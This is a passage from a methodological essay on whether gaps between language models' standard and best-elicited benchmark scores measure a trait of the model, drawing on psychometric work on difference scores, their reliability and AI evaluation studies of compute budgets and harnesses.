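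Cronbach and Furby distinguished four purposes for which researchers calculated gains, and suggested an alternative for each. One purpose was to measure the effect of a treatment. In a randomised experiment, they would compare the groups' second scores, adjusted for the first. With a single group, the average gain is the difference between the two averages, so there is no need to calculate each person's gain. Likewise, an evaluator can find out how much a prompt helps on average without treating any model's gap as a measurement of that model. If the groups were not formed at random, Cronbach and Furby thought that no adjustment could make the comparison sound. Their objection would apply if each company tested its own models in its own harness and someone then compared the gains.

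Another purpose of gain scores was to find out what kind of person learns fastest. Cronbach and Furby would instead ask how the second score depends on the first score and on other facts about the person. As the algebra above shows, this answers the question without a gain score.

Researchers also used gains to identify individuals, much as an evaluator might flag a model with a worryingly large gap. Cronbach and Furby thought raw gains were hardly defensible for this purpose, because they tend to favour people with low first scores. They proposed predicting each person's second score from everything known earlier and looking for people who scored far above or below the prediction.

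In the worked example, each extra point on the lower score raises the expected higher score by r·SD_H/SD_L, or 0.4 points. Suppose the lower score averages 50 and the higher score averages 70. Model P scores 40 and 68, and Model Q scores 60 and 78.

| Model | Lower score | Higher score | Gap | Expected higher score | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | 68 | 28 | 66 | +2 |
| Q | 60 | 78 | 18 | 74 | +4 |

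P has the larger gap, but Q did better than an evaluator would expect from its lower score. Cronbach and Furby's full method also corrects the scores for measurement error and uses any other information available. They warned that the surprise, the difference between the actual and expected scores, is not a corrected gain, because it leaves out a part of the gain that may include real change. They also thought luck was very hard to rule out. Here the surprises have a standard deviation of 3 points, so neither model is remarkable.

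The last purpose comes closest to claim (c), that the gap is a trait of its own. Cronbach and Furby gave the example of the Stroop test, in which people read colour names more slowly when the ink is a different colour. Psychologists subtracted one reading speed from the other and treated the difference as a measure of interference. Cronbach and Furby asked why anyone should subtract exactly 1.00 times the other score. Researchers should estimate the best value of a in the general form, H − aL, from data. Fixing a at 1 in advance could hide a discovery, so Cronbach and Furby usually preferred to keep the two scores separate.

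They also doubted that a gain reflects the same process in everyone. In studies of people learning physical coordination tasks, quick learners seemed to work out the instructions early, while slower learners gained from understanding them later. Equal gains at a given stage could therefore have different causes. Similarly, a new prompt could raise two models' scores by 10 points each by stopping one from giving answers in the wrong format and giving the other time to solve harder problems.

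### Edwards's test

Jeffrey Edwards, an organisational psychologist, turned the question about weights into a test. His field made heavy use of difference scores, for example between the job that people have and the job that they want. Edwards (1994), in *Regression Analysis as an Alternative to Difference Scores*, recommends predicting the outcome from both scores:

Y = b₀ + b₁L + b₂H

A researcher who uses only D assumes that b₁ = −b₂. Edwards treats this as a hypothesis and would accept it only under certain conditions.

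The two scores must together explain a statistically significant share of the variation in the outcome. Otherwise, scores that predict nothing would pass, because two coefficients of zero are also equal and opposite.

The coefficients must then be equal in size and opposite in sign. Coefficients of 0.5 on H and −0.5 on L would pass this test, but the 0.6 and 0.2 in the earlier equation would fail, given enough data, because both are positive. The researcher can also run the test by comparing the prediction from both scores with the prediction from D alone. If the two scores explain significantly more of the variation in the outcome, the researcher should reject the difference score.

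Finally, adding further terms, such as L², H² or L × H, must not help predict the outcome. For example, a gap of 10 points might matter a lot for models that start at 80% and hardly at all for models that start at 20%. A straight-line equation might not capture this difference, but one with the extra terms would.

The test guards against an easy mistake. Suppose a model's failure rate at work depends only on its standard score and not on the higher score. With the spreads from the worked example, the gap would still correlate at 0.89 with the failure rate, so it would look like an excellent warning sign. A regression on both scores would expose the error by giving H a coefficient of zero. *Ten Difference Score Myths* (Edwards, 2001) describes a similar mistake in research on whether jobs meet people's expectations. Published difference scores seldom hold up under this kind of scrutiny. *Toward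 a Holistic Perspective of Congruence Research With the Polynomial Regression Model* reanalysed 31 articles that used a related test and found that the claimed effect of an exact match met all the conditions in only three.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. With a dozen models, even quite unequal coefficients may not differ significantly. A correlation of 0.8 between the two scores also makes the variance of each estimated coefficient about 2.8 times as large as it would be if the scores were uncorrelated. And regression assumes that the predictors contain no measurement error, so noise in one score can make equal coefficients look unequal. Edwards acknowledges the problems of noise and sample size, and recommends collecting more data and using statistical models that allow for measurement error. Collecting more data is harder for AI evaluators, who can't add models as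 easily as psychologists recruit people.

Sorting models into groups with large, medium and small gaps doesn't avoid the problem either because, as Edwards points out, the groups are still based on a difference score. Splitting a normally distributed difference into three equal groups also reduces the variance it explains by about 26%.

### Tisak and Smith's defence

In 1994 the *Journal of Management* published a debate between Edwards and two defenders of difference scores, John Tisak and Carlla Smith. Bedeian and Day (1994) introduced the debate in *Difference Scores*. According to Edwards, Tisak and Smith accepted that difference scores can have serious problems, including unreliability, but wanted researchers to check each data set for them before giving the scores up. Williams and Zimmerman, in *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?*, also think critics have exaggerated the unreliability.

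If a supervisor and an employee describe the same job differently, the employee may experience role conflict. Neither description measures role conflict, so Tisak and Smith argued that the difference represents a separate concept. Edwards replied that it is separate from either description alone but not from the two together, because anyone who has both can see how far apart they are. The difference also doesn't show how high the scores are, since a gap of 10 points could mean 20 and 30 or 80 and 90.

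The two sides in this exchange seem to have been answering different questions. Edwards is right that the difference contains no extra information, but that doesn't settle whether the employee is unhappy because of the conflict between the two descriptions rather than because of either description itself.

Tisak and Smith also called it "inherently unfair" to compare a difference score, which has one coefficient, with an equation that has several. They proposed a more flexible version:

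Y = b₀ + b₁D + b₂D²

Edwards showed that this is still a special case of an equation with L, H, L², H² and L × H. It requires the coefficients of L and H to be equal and opposite, those of L² and H² to be equal, and that of L × H to be −2 times either of those. Edwards has the stronger argument here, because the new equation allows the effect of a gap to curve but still makes the disputed assumption that a gap of 10 points has the same effect whether the scores are low or high.

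The disagreement eventually narrowed. Tisak and Smith wrote that they mainly wanted to change the order of work, so that researchers start with a simple difference and gradually relax its assumptions. Edwards thought this reasonable if each step corresponds to a meaningful hypothesis. He later noted that Tisak had co-authored a paper in favour of the regression method, and concluded that little debate remained, though he was himself a party to it.

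### When the difference is what matters

The redundancy argument alone doesn't show that the gap is unimportant, because a difference can matter even when it adds no information to the two values it is calculated from. For example, the rate at which heat flows through a wall depends on the difference in temperature between its two sides, yet this difference adds nothing to a prediction that already uses both temperatures.

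Even with temperature, whether the difference is the right quantity depends on the outcome being predicted. For heat conducted through a wall, the temperature difference would pass Edwards's test. If an experimenter predicted the heat flow from both temperatures, the coefficients would be equal and opposite, and no further terms would be needed as long as the wall conducts equally well at every temperature. Heat radiation, however, depends on the difference between the fourth powers of the absolute temperatures, so a ten-degree difference near 1,000 kelvin transfers about 37 times as much heat as the same difference near 300 kelvin.

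So the reply to the sceptics succeeds when there is good reason to expect the outcome to depend on the difference at every level of the scores, and the data support this. Predicting from D also takes one coefficient instead of two, so it may do better on new cases if the assumption is true and the sample is small. D cannot improve on the best possible prediction from the two scores, but an evaluator with a dozen models can only estimate that prediction.

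Some psychological theories do treat the difference between two traits as the central quantity. *Mind the gap: A review and recommendations* (2019, unrelated to the paper by Song and colleagues) discusses the theory that teenagers take risks when their desire for excitement exceeds their self-control. In its example, three teenagers have different levels of each trait but the same imbalance, so all three should have the same risk. But the equation in this example ignores the sign of the difference, so it predicts just as much risk for a teenager whose self-control exceeds his desire for excitement by the same amount, which hardly fits the theory. A regression on both traits could reveal this problem.

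For language models, a comparable theory would have to explain why a model that goes from 20% to 40% should resemble one that goes from 70% to 90%. The resemblance is hard to believe if the outcome is the number of bugs a model fixes, since the second model is better under both conditions. It is easier to believe if someone has relied on the lower score. Suppose a developer chooses safeguards to match a model's standard score, and users then find prompts that produce the higher one. The safeguards will fall short by an amount that depends on the gap, perhaps regardless of how high the two scores are. Calculating the gap makes sense here, but it measures the developer's error and need not be a stable trait of the model.

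The algebra is therefore mainly a reason not to treat a successful prediction as evidence for claim (c). It doesn't refute claim (b), that the gap measures how much ability the model didn't show. If the higher score measured exactly what the model could do, and the lower score exactly what it showed, the difference would be the ability it didn't show, even though it would add no information to the two scores. The difficulty with (b) is establishing what the two scores measure.

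## The view that the gap describes the test conditions and not the model

Some evaluators think the gap between a model's two scores is the effect of a change in the test conditions, such as the prompt, the tools or the computing budget. On this view, the gap depends on both the model and the method, so a different method will produce a different gap even if the model stays the same. Similarly, a runner who covers 400 metres in 60 seconds on a track might need 75 seconds on sand. The 15-second difference is the effect of sand on that runner, and it would change if the sand were wet.

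People who hold this view can accept that models sometimes fail to show what they can do, but they doubt that the size of a gap measures how much ability a model failed to show.

### How much a larger budget adds

The most systematic evidence comes from AISI. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, studied how scores depend on the computing that a model uses while working on a task, measured in tokens. They ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, on five benchmarks:

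- FrontierMath (advanced mathematics)
- Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields)
- TerminalBench (tasks at a computer's command line)
- SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software)
- HealthBench (medical conversations)

They also reused AISI's results on two hacking benchmarks.

All six models ran in the same harness, which summarised long histories and accepted up to 999 answers per run. The harness reported whether each answer was right in half of the runs, and only confirmed that it had saved the answer in the rest.

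McFadyen and colleagues compared the typical budget in published evaluations with a larger one. They also measured the gains from submitting more than one answer and from splitting the largest budget between ten shorter runs, counting a success if any run succeeded. The table gives the average gains in points.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain from larger budget | Gain from resubmitting | Gain from ten short runs |
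|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 | 28.3 |

A larger budget raises models' scores far more on FrontierMath than on HealthBench, but the reverse is true of ten short runs. It is hard to say which gain should count as the elicitation gap on either benchmark.

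Some of them are also less reliable than they look. The FrontierMath set had only twelve problems, so a gain of 11.7 points is about one and a half problems. On HealthBench, the last two columns count an answer as a success if it earned at least 38% of the available marks. A small language model did the marking, and its marks often differed from those of stronger models, being higher about as often as lower. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out. They would cancel out in an average, but the best of ten runs tends to be one that was marked too generously, so part of the 28.3 points is probably noise.

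The gain from a larger budget depends heavily on the starting budget. On TerminalBench the typical budget was 73% of the largest, while on HealthBench the largest budget was 625 times the typical one. Dividing each gain by the number of tenfold increases in budget gives roughly 12 points on FrontierMath, 9 on TerminalBench, 6 on Humanity's Last Exam, 1 on SWE-Bench Pro and 0.1 on HealthBench. TerminalBench, which seemed to gain almost nothing, ranks second by this measure. AISI's summary blog post, *More compute, more capability*, starts from 1 million tokens instead and reports that performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25% between there and 10 million.

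The point at which the budget ends also matters. McFadyen and colleagues counted a score as levelling off if, over the last doubling of the budget, it rose at a rate of less than 1 point per tenfold increase. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench, as were all ten on a set of 71 short hacking exercises and three of the five on a simulated attack on a company's network. Every model had levelled off on HealthBench, and the results on the other three benchmarks were mixed.

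AISI describes a score on a rising curve as a lower bound. If so, the gap is a lower bound too, and an evaluator with a larger budget will find a larger gap. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports that each doubling of the token budget raised success on hacking tasks by about the same number of points. If each doubling adds 3 points, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens gives a gap of 13 points, but an evaluator who stops at 10 million will report a gap of 6.

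Feedback changed the gap even when the budgets stayed the same. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when models learned whether their answers were right and 8.3 when they didn't. Even the 8.3 may be too high, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was right, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the scores on most benchmarks.

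### One model in two harnesses

ARC Prize's two headline scores for GPT-6 Astra show the same dependence on method. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's private reasoning. The gap between the harnesses varies with reasoning effort, as the first section showed, and the effect of reasoning effort also varies with the harness. Going from no reasoning effort to the maximum adds 27.5 points in the Standard harness and only 1.9 in the Provider Adapter. Going from none to low lowers the score by 17.7 points in the Standard harness and raises it by 1.3 in the Provider Adapter. So the two harnesses would give an evaluator very different estimates of how much ability Astra leaves unshown when it doesn't reason.

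The higher-scoring runs cost less, although people often think of elicitation as spending more on a model. At maximum effort, the Provider Adapter runs cost $17,332 and the Standard runs $26,098. On the combinations of game and effort setting that Astra solved in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time. OpenAI gave a likely reason in its earlier experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol. Without its private reasoning from previous moves, the model had to work out the game again each time. OpenAI concluded that evaluations rarely measure models in isolation.

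One could say that the Standard harness hides what the model can do, or that the Provider Adapter helps it. The scores fit both descriptions. On the conditional account of capability, both harnesses are background conditions, and the question is which one suits the purpose.

The same confusion can distort comparisons between models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including in the outlet's own coverage, although Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter harness and Sol's from the Standard harness. In the Standard harness, Astra leads by 54.9 points. The remaining 37.2 points of the apparent lead come from changing Astra's harness and, slightly, its reasoning effort. The 54.9-point lead is also specific to one harness. If Sol had scored 50% in the Provider Adapter,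 Astra would have led by 49.9 points there.

### Gaps from counting and reporting

An evaluator can produce a large gap without running the model again. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports Claude Sonnet's results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Sonnet sometimes ran out of tokens before it gave an answer. It was right on 84.0% of the questions it finished, but on only 62.6% of all questions. The 21.4-point gap comes entirely from whether the evaluator excludes unfinished answers or counts them as wrong. The same choice moves DeepSeek-V4-flash from 94.8% to 73.0%.

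Chen and colleagues then gave Sonnet difficult questions on the same subjects from a newer collection, which models are less likely to have seen in training. It scored 54.7%, a further drop of 7.9 points. They think earlier exposure to GPQA may explain this drop, but acknowledge that the two sets of questions may differ in other ways. Someone who attributed the whole drop from 84.0% to 54.7% to contamination would have reported a gap of 29.3 points, nearly three quarters of which had nothing to do with contamination.

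They explain the 21.4 points as survivorship bias, meaning that models tend not to finish questions they can't solve, so excluding unfinished questions inflates the score. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by giving Sonnet more tokens. The two percentages imply that Sonnet left about a quarter of the questions unfinished. With a larger budget, it might have solved none of them and stayed at 62.6%, or solved all of them and reached about 88%. The gap would be 21.4 points in either case, so it doesn't show how many more questions Sonnet could have solved without the token limit.

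Published research adds a gap between the model researchers tested and the models readers think the result describes. Gringras and Salahshoor call this the publication elicitation gap. Researchers may test an older model, or a cheaper version of the best one available at the time, and may not report the model's settings. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half of abstracts still state their conclusions about "AI" in general.

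Gringras and Salahshoor measured the distance between models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The median paper tested a model 10.45 points below the best one available at the time of testing. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. But most papers don't state when the tests took place, so they usually had to estimate the date. Among the 746 papers that did state it, the median was 3.52 points. Researchers who report dates may take more care over which model they test, so both figures can be right. This gap describes the research literature, not any model. Gringras and Salahshoor caution that they don't know whether a better model would have changed any particular result.

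They illustrate how shortfalls can compound by multiplying the shares of performance that remain when a study uses an older model, no tools, no reasoning and so on. In their example, about 12% is left. This assumes that each setting has the same proportional effect whatever the others are. They acknowledge that settings interact in practice, and that four of their shares come from comparisons that also changed the model. The assumption fails badly in Astra's results, where reasoning effort mattered a lot in one harness and hardly at all in the other.

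### The part of a gap that could belong to the model

Statisticians deal with this kind of dependence by splitting each score into parts:

score = overall average + model effect + condition effect + interaction + error

The model effect is how far a model's average score is above or below the overall average. The condition effect is the same difference for a test condition, averaged over all the models. The interaction is how much better or worse a model does under a particular condition than expected from those two effects, and the error is luck.

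When an evaluator subtracts one of a model's scores from the other, the overall average and the model effect cancel out:

gap = difference in condition effects + difference in interactions + difference in errors

The difference in condition effects is the same for every model. Luck aside, then, gaps can differ between models only because of the interaction. Here are three models with a standard prompt and a better one, in a case where every score rises equally and a case where the scores rise unequally:

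| Model | Standard prompt | Better prompt, equal gains | Gap | Better prompt, unequal gains | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 45 | 15 | 35 | 5 |
| B | 50 | 65 | 15 | 65 | 15 |
| C | 70 | 85 | 15 | 95 | 25 |

With equal gains, differences between the models account for 83% of the variation in the six scores and the prompt for 17%. There is no interaction, so every model has the same gap. With unequal gains, the models account for 85%, the prompt for 11% and the interaction for about 3%. The average gap is still 15 points, but C's gap is now five times as large as A's. An interaction can therefore account for very little of the variation in scores but all of the variation in gaps.

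Equal gaps would count against claim (c), that the gap is a trait that differs between models, but not against claim (b), that the gap measures ability a model has but didn't show. All three models might have had 15 points of ability that the standard prompt didn't bring out.

Claim (c) requires the gap to differ between models, but that isn't enough, because another prompt might reverse the order of the gaps. If the gap is a trait, the models that gain most from one method should also tend to gain most from others.

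### Whether newer models gain more

Those who think gaps reveal something about models can cite AISI's finding of such an interaction. AISI reports that newer models gain more from extra computing than older ones do. One of its measures is the length of hacking task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best current models, this rises from about 2 hours with a 2.5-million-token budget to about 14 hours with 50 million. Among models released over the past year, the trend is also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. In its March 2026 post, AISI compared models with the same type of scaffolding and concluded that the ability to use a large budget depends on the model, though it couldn't precisely separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's.

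Tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens, so a small budget cuts off the longest tasks first. The simulated network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tight limit therefore hides more of a strong model's ability than of a weak one's. This is probably the best support for claim (b) in AISI's results, because some runs ended before the model could finish.

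But the interaction isn't equally clear everywhere. McFadyen and colleagues used Kendall's τ to measure how closely models' release order matches the order of their gains. τ is 1 if a newer model always gains more than an older one, −1 if it always gains less, and about 0 if there is no relationship. For the larger budgets, they defined gain as the average rise in score per tenfold increase in tokens, from the point where a model first passes 5% success until its curve levels off or the budget runs out.

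| Benchmark | τ for larger budgets | τ for ten short runs |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking exercises | 0.94 | not tested |
| FrontierMath | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| TerminalBench | 0.60 | −0.73 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.20 | −0.33 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.07 | −0.47 |
| HealthBench | −0.07 | −0.47 |

The result for the hacking exercises covers ten models and is very unlikely to be due to chance. The other results each cover six models, and six models in random order would reach a τ of 0.6 or more about 7% of the time. On the last three benchmarks, there is little sign that newer models gain more from larger budgets.

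The measure also favours models with high final scores. Every curve starts at about 5%, so a model that ends higher gains more in total and will usually gain it faster. On the hacking exercises, the τ between release date and final score is also 0.94. The rate of gain may therefore add little information beyond the final score, as the sceptics in the previous section would expect.

With ten short runs, the pattern is reversed, and newer models gained less than older ones on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse with ten short runs than with a single long one. An evaluator who measured gaps on FrontierMath or TerminalBench with larger budgets would tend to find the largest gaps in the newer models, while one who used short runs would tend to find the smallest gaps in them. If the gap measured a general tendency to leave ability unshown, the two methods should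 presumably agree more closely.

Limited headroom may be part of the reason, since newer models already solve more tasks in one run, but it can explain only a small gain and not a loss. Newer models may also be better at sustaining a long piece of work, so they score higher when a run gets longer and lower when the evaluator breaks it up. This would explain both columns. The difference between models would be real and might even be stable, although McFadyen and colleagues tested models from only two companies. But it would be a skill at using long runs rather than hidden ability, and the evaluator would measure it better with several budgets than with one subtraction.

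### If only the highest score matters

A risk assessor might not care about the gap. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on the score that particular models will achieve on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. This definition doesn't use the lower score. Suppose one model rises from 20% to 60% on a hacking test and another from 55% to 60%, and nobody could get more than 60% from either. The two models are equally dangerous as measured by this test. The first model's 40-point gap mainly shows that its standard run was a poor test.

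AISI similarly argues that policymakers and developers need accurate estimates of the ceiling, not scores at a fixed budget. Its runs with up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, so an attacker could easily afford many of them. This position depends on claim (a), that the higher score is the better estimate, but not on (b) or (c).

This view has its own difficulty, which is that the highest score an evaluator has found is a lower bound on what a model can do, while the definition requires an upper bound. All ten models were still improving on the hacking exercises at 50 million tokens, and AISI reports that the latest models score higher still with more than 100 million. An assessor who just recorded the highest score so far would underestimate the risk. A gap is useful here as a check on the test. If the last doubling of the token budget added several points, the evaluator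 should keep raising it or allow a margin. If it added nothing, more tokens alone probably won't help, although better tools still might. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets" in a similar way, by checking whether extra computing still lets a model complete harder tasks.

The highest attainable score also depends on the deployment. Telling a model whether each answer is right is realistic in hacking, where an attack either works or doesn't. McFadyen and colleagues point out that this is much less realistic for open-ended expert questions, so most users may be unable to get the 15.5-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam. They also note that scores at small budgets show what people with few resources could do. An assessor who worries about lone amateurs as well as well-funded groups would therefore need scores at several budgets, including small ones.

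## Whether a gap can be measured reliably enough to compare models

If a better prompt raises one model's score by 10 points and another's by 14, the second model may respond more strongly to the prompt, or the difference may be due to chance. Ranking models by their gaps makes sense only if most of the variation in the gaps isn't due to chance, which may not be true even when both scores are very reliable.

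### What subtraction does to reliability

The variance of a score across models has a true part and an error part. For the lower score L, the true part is rel_L·SD_L², where rel_L is the reliability of L and SD_L is its standard deviation. Subtracting L from the higher score H removes the variation that the two scores share, which depends on their correlation r. If the errors in the two scores are unrelated, all the shared variation is true variation, so the subtraction removes true variance but leaves the errors of both scores. The reliability of the gap D is therefore

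rel_D = (rel_H·SD_H² + rel_L·SD_L² − 2r·SD_H·SD_L) / (SD_H² + SD_L² − 2r·SD_H·SD_L)

When both scores have the same standard deviation, this simplifies to

rel_D = (mean of rel_H and rel_L − r) / (1 − r)

Suppose both scores have a reliability of 0.95 and a variance of 1. Measurement error then adds 0.05 to the variance of each score and 0.1 to the variance of the gap. If the scores correlate at 0.90 across models, the gap has a variance of 0.2, so half of its variance is error and its reliability is 0.50. If they correlate at 0.70, the gap has a variance of 0.6, so only a sixth is error and its reliability is 0.83. Most AI evaluations are probably closer to the first case, since strong models tend to do well under both conditions.

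Better measurement can make the gap much more reliable. In the first case, cutting the error in each score from 5% of its variance to 1% would take about five times as much data and would raise the reliability of the gap from 0.50 to 0.84. The correlation between the scores would also rise slightly, to 0.94, because noise would lower it less. Williams and Zimmerman point out that textbook tables vary the reliability of the tests while keeping this correlation fixed, although it partly depends on that reliability.

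### The defence of difference scores

Textbooks often use reliabilities like 0.50 to show that difference scores are unreliable. Williams and Zimmerman, who cite an earlier defence of difference scores by Rogosa and Willett (1983), reply that such figures assume the two sets of scores have equal spreads and are highly correlated. If two tests are equally reliable, the difference between their scores is least reliable when the spreads are equal. An effective treatment also tends to change the spread. For example, pupils who all know very little before a course may differ widely after it.

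In the worked example from the section on redundancy, the standard deviation is 10 for the lower score and 5 for the higher one, and the scores have a correlation of 0.8. If both scores have a reliability of 0.95, the reliability of the gap is 38.75/45, or 0.86. It would be 0.75 if the standard deviations were equal. The gap is therefore reliable, but it is largely redundant because the lower score accounts for 80% of its variation. The part of the higher score that the lower one doesn't predict has a reliability of about 0.77.

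Some of Williams and Zimmerman's own examples have a similar weakness. In one, the first score has a tenth of the spread of the second, the reliabilities are 0.50 and 0.90, and the difference has a reliability of 0.89. But this difference correlates with the second score at more than 0.99, so it is nearly the same measurement. In another, the difference correlates with an outcome at 0.65, but the second score alone correlates with it at 0.70.

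The point about correlated errors is more useful to AI evaluators. If luck pushes both scores in the same direction, much of it cancels in the subtraction, and the formula above underestimates the gap's reliability. In the example where the scores correlate at 0.90, a correlation of 0.5 between their errors would raise the gap's reliability from 0.50 to 0.75. Errors could easily correlate when a model answers the same questions in both runs, since an unusually easy set raises both scores.

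Williams and Zimmerman claim only that formulas can't rule out reliable difference scores, not that such scores are usually reliable. Evaluators therefore have to check the reliability of each gap. Karatoprak Ersen, Lee and Yarbrough (2025) explain in *Reliability of Difference Scores Obtained from Nested Data* that this is already expected in education. Under the professional standards for testing, anyone who interprets and acts on a difference between scores should report its reliability.

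### An effect that nearly everyone shows

Every attempt in a replication project reproduced the Stroop effect, in which people respond more slowly when a colour word and its ink don't match. In *The reliability paradox*, Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) asked whether such dependable effects also rank people consistently. They tested three groups of about 40 to 60 students, each in two sessions three weeks apart. The tasks in the table all compare performance when two pieces of information conflict with performance when they agree.

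| Task and measure | Reliability of the two scores | Reliability of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Stroop, response time (first group) | 0.77 and 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Stroop, response time (second group) | 0.72 and 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Flanker, response time (first group) | 0.74 and 0.66 | 0.40 |
| Flanker, response time (second group) | 0.69 and 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Number and hand, response time | 0.69 and 0.74 | 0.22 |
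| Small letters, response time | 0.69 and 0.68 | 0.14 |
| Small letters, errors | 0.56 and 0.80 | 0.82 |

In the flanker task, people identify which way an arrow points when other arrows surround it. The number task relies on people's tendency to respond faster to small numbers with the left hand. In the last task, people identify small letters that together form a large one.

Surprisingly, the differences were not especially noisy. In the first flanker study, the difference between the two response times had a typical error of 15 milliseconds, compared with 24 and 32 for the response times themselves. If those two errors had been independent, the difference would have had an error of 40. An error of only 15 means they correlated at about 0.9, perhaps because a student who was tired that day was slow in both conditions. But the subtraction also removed lasting differences in students' general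 speed, and the remaining variation between students was so small that even a small error mattered.

The errors in the small-letter task are an exception, and Williams and Zimmerman's argument explains why. Students seldom made mistakes when the letters agreed, so that score varied little, and the difference mostly reflected the score for conflicting letters. (One student with very many errors also helped. Without that student the reliability was 0.74.)

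The psychologists Overall and Woodward pointed out in 1975 that unreliable difference scores can give a powerful test of whether an average has changed. *Reliability and statistical power* (Krajcsi, 2026) traces this paradox to two uses of the word "reliability". Researchers tend to think of it as the absence of noise, but the usual coefficient depends on the ratio of real differences between people to noise. The power of a test of the average depends on the sum of the two.

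A better prompt might raise the scores of 20 models by 10 points on average, with an error of 2 points in each gap. If every model's true gain is exactly 10, the gaps differ only by chance, so their reliability is zero. The average gain is still over 22 times its standard error, which is strong evidence that the prompt works. If the true gains have a standard deviation of 6 points, the reliability rises to 0.90, but the average gain is only about 7 times its standard error. The second set of gaps is much better for ranking models and somewhat worse for showing that the prompt helps.

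Fleiss disagreed with Overall and Woodward in 1976, arguing that reliability and power can also rise together. According to Krajcsi, later work showed that each side had held a different quantity constant. Reducing noise raises both reliability and power, while reducing the real differences between people raises power but lowers reliability. Hedge and colleagues think so many classic tasks rank people badly because experimenters chose tasks in which everyone behaved alike. Krajcsi is more cautious about how common the problem is, because researchers studying it have mostly picked tasks that use difference scores.

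### Attempts at repair

Dividing one score by the other, instead of subtracting, doesn't obviously make the comparison more reliable. Dunlap, Kennedy and colleagues (1989), in *Problems with individual difference measures based on some componential cognitive paradigms*, calculated differences, ratios and slopes from several laboratory tasks. The direct measures were highly reliable, but all three kinds of derived score had reliabilities near zero.

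More sophisticated statistical methods have also had limited success. Donzallaz, Böhm and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the reliability of individual differences for various measurement models*, tried models that describe response times more realistically, but these improved reliability in only one of four Stroop datasets. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize* used a model that separates variation between people from variation between trials, but could only place the correlation between one Stroop task and one flanker task somewhere between −0.27 and 0.39.

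Collecting more data works better. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* tested more than 250 people, tracked how reliability rose with the number of trials, and found that one session may not be enough to measure a stable trait. In *Replicate Me if You Can*, each person read about 2,000 words per session, and the extra time they spent on longer words was consistent across sessions.

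Redesigning the task may be the most promising approach. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* reports that making people pay more attention to the conflicting information produced reliable differences in fewer than 100 trials per task. But a new design isn't enough by itself. In the experiments in *A spatial version of the Stroop task*, the most reliable main effect had a reliability of only 0.39, and it was the only one that didn't appear in the group average.

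Low reliability also hides relationships between gaps. Noise shrinks a correlation in a predictable way:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

If models' gaps in mathematics and coding each had a reliability of 0.50, a perfect correlation between the true gaps would appear as a correlation of 0.50. A weak correlation between noisy gaps is therefore poor evidence against claim (c), that the gap is a trait. Hedge and colleagues found a correlation of 0.14 between Stroop and flanker differences, which rose to 0.25 when they divided it by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities.

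That correction can go badly wrong when the reliabilities are uncertain. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, applied it to two measures of how difficult pictures are for an image classifier, separately for each of 100 categories. In 70 of them, the corrected correlation was above 1 or below −1, which is impossible. They recommend leaving a correlation uncorrected unless both reliabilities are clearly above zero.

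### Noise from questions, runs and prompts

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, from the same textbook as the validity chapter, distinguishes sources of noise in language models' scores: the choice of questions, randomness in the model's answers, the wording of the prompt and disagreement between markers. The remedy depends on the source. For example, adding questions doesn't correct for a marker who favours long answers.

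The choice of questions matters less for a gap than for a single score, because both runs normally use the same ones. The new prompt may still happen to suit these questions more than others of the same kind. Repeated runs show how much a model's answers vary when nothing else changes. The wording of the prompt is harder to account for. If the claim is about better prompting in general, an evaluator who tests one better prompt has a sample of one, no matter how many questions and runs they add.

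Suppose a model answers 500 questions once under each condition, and 20% of its answers change from wrong to right or from right to wrong. If 15% improve and 5% get worse, the gap is 10 points. Count each improvement as +1, each deterioration as −1 and everything else as 0. The average of these numbers is 0.10 and the average of their squares is 0.20, so the variance is 0.20 − 0.10², or 0.19. The standard error of the gap is

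√(0.19/500) = 0.0195, or about 2 points

The 95% interval for the gap runs from about 6 to 14 points. An evaluator who wrongly treated the two runs, which scored 50% and 60%, as separate samples of questions would get a standard error of 3.1 points.

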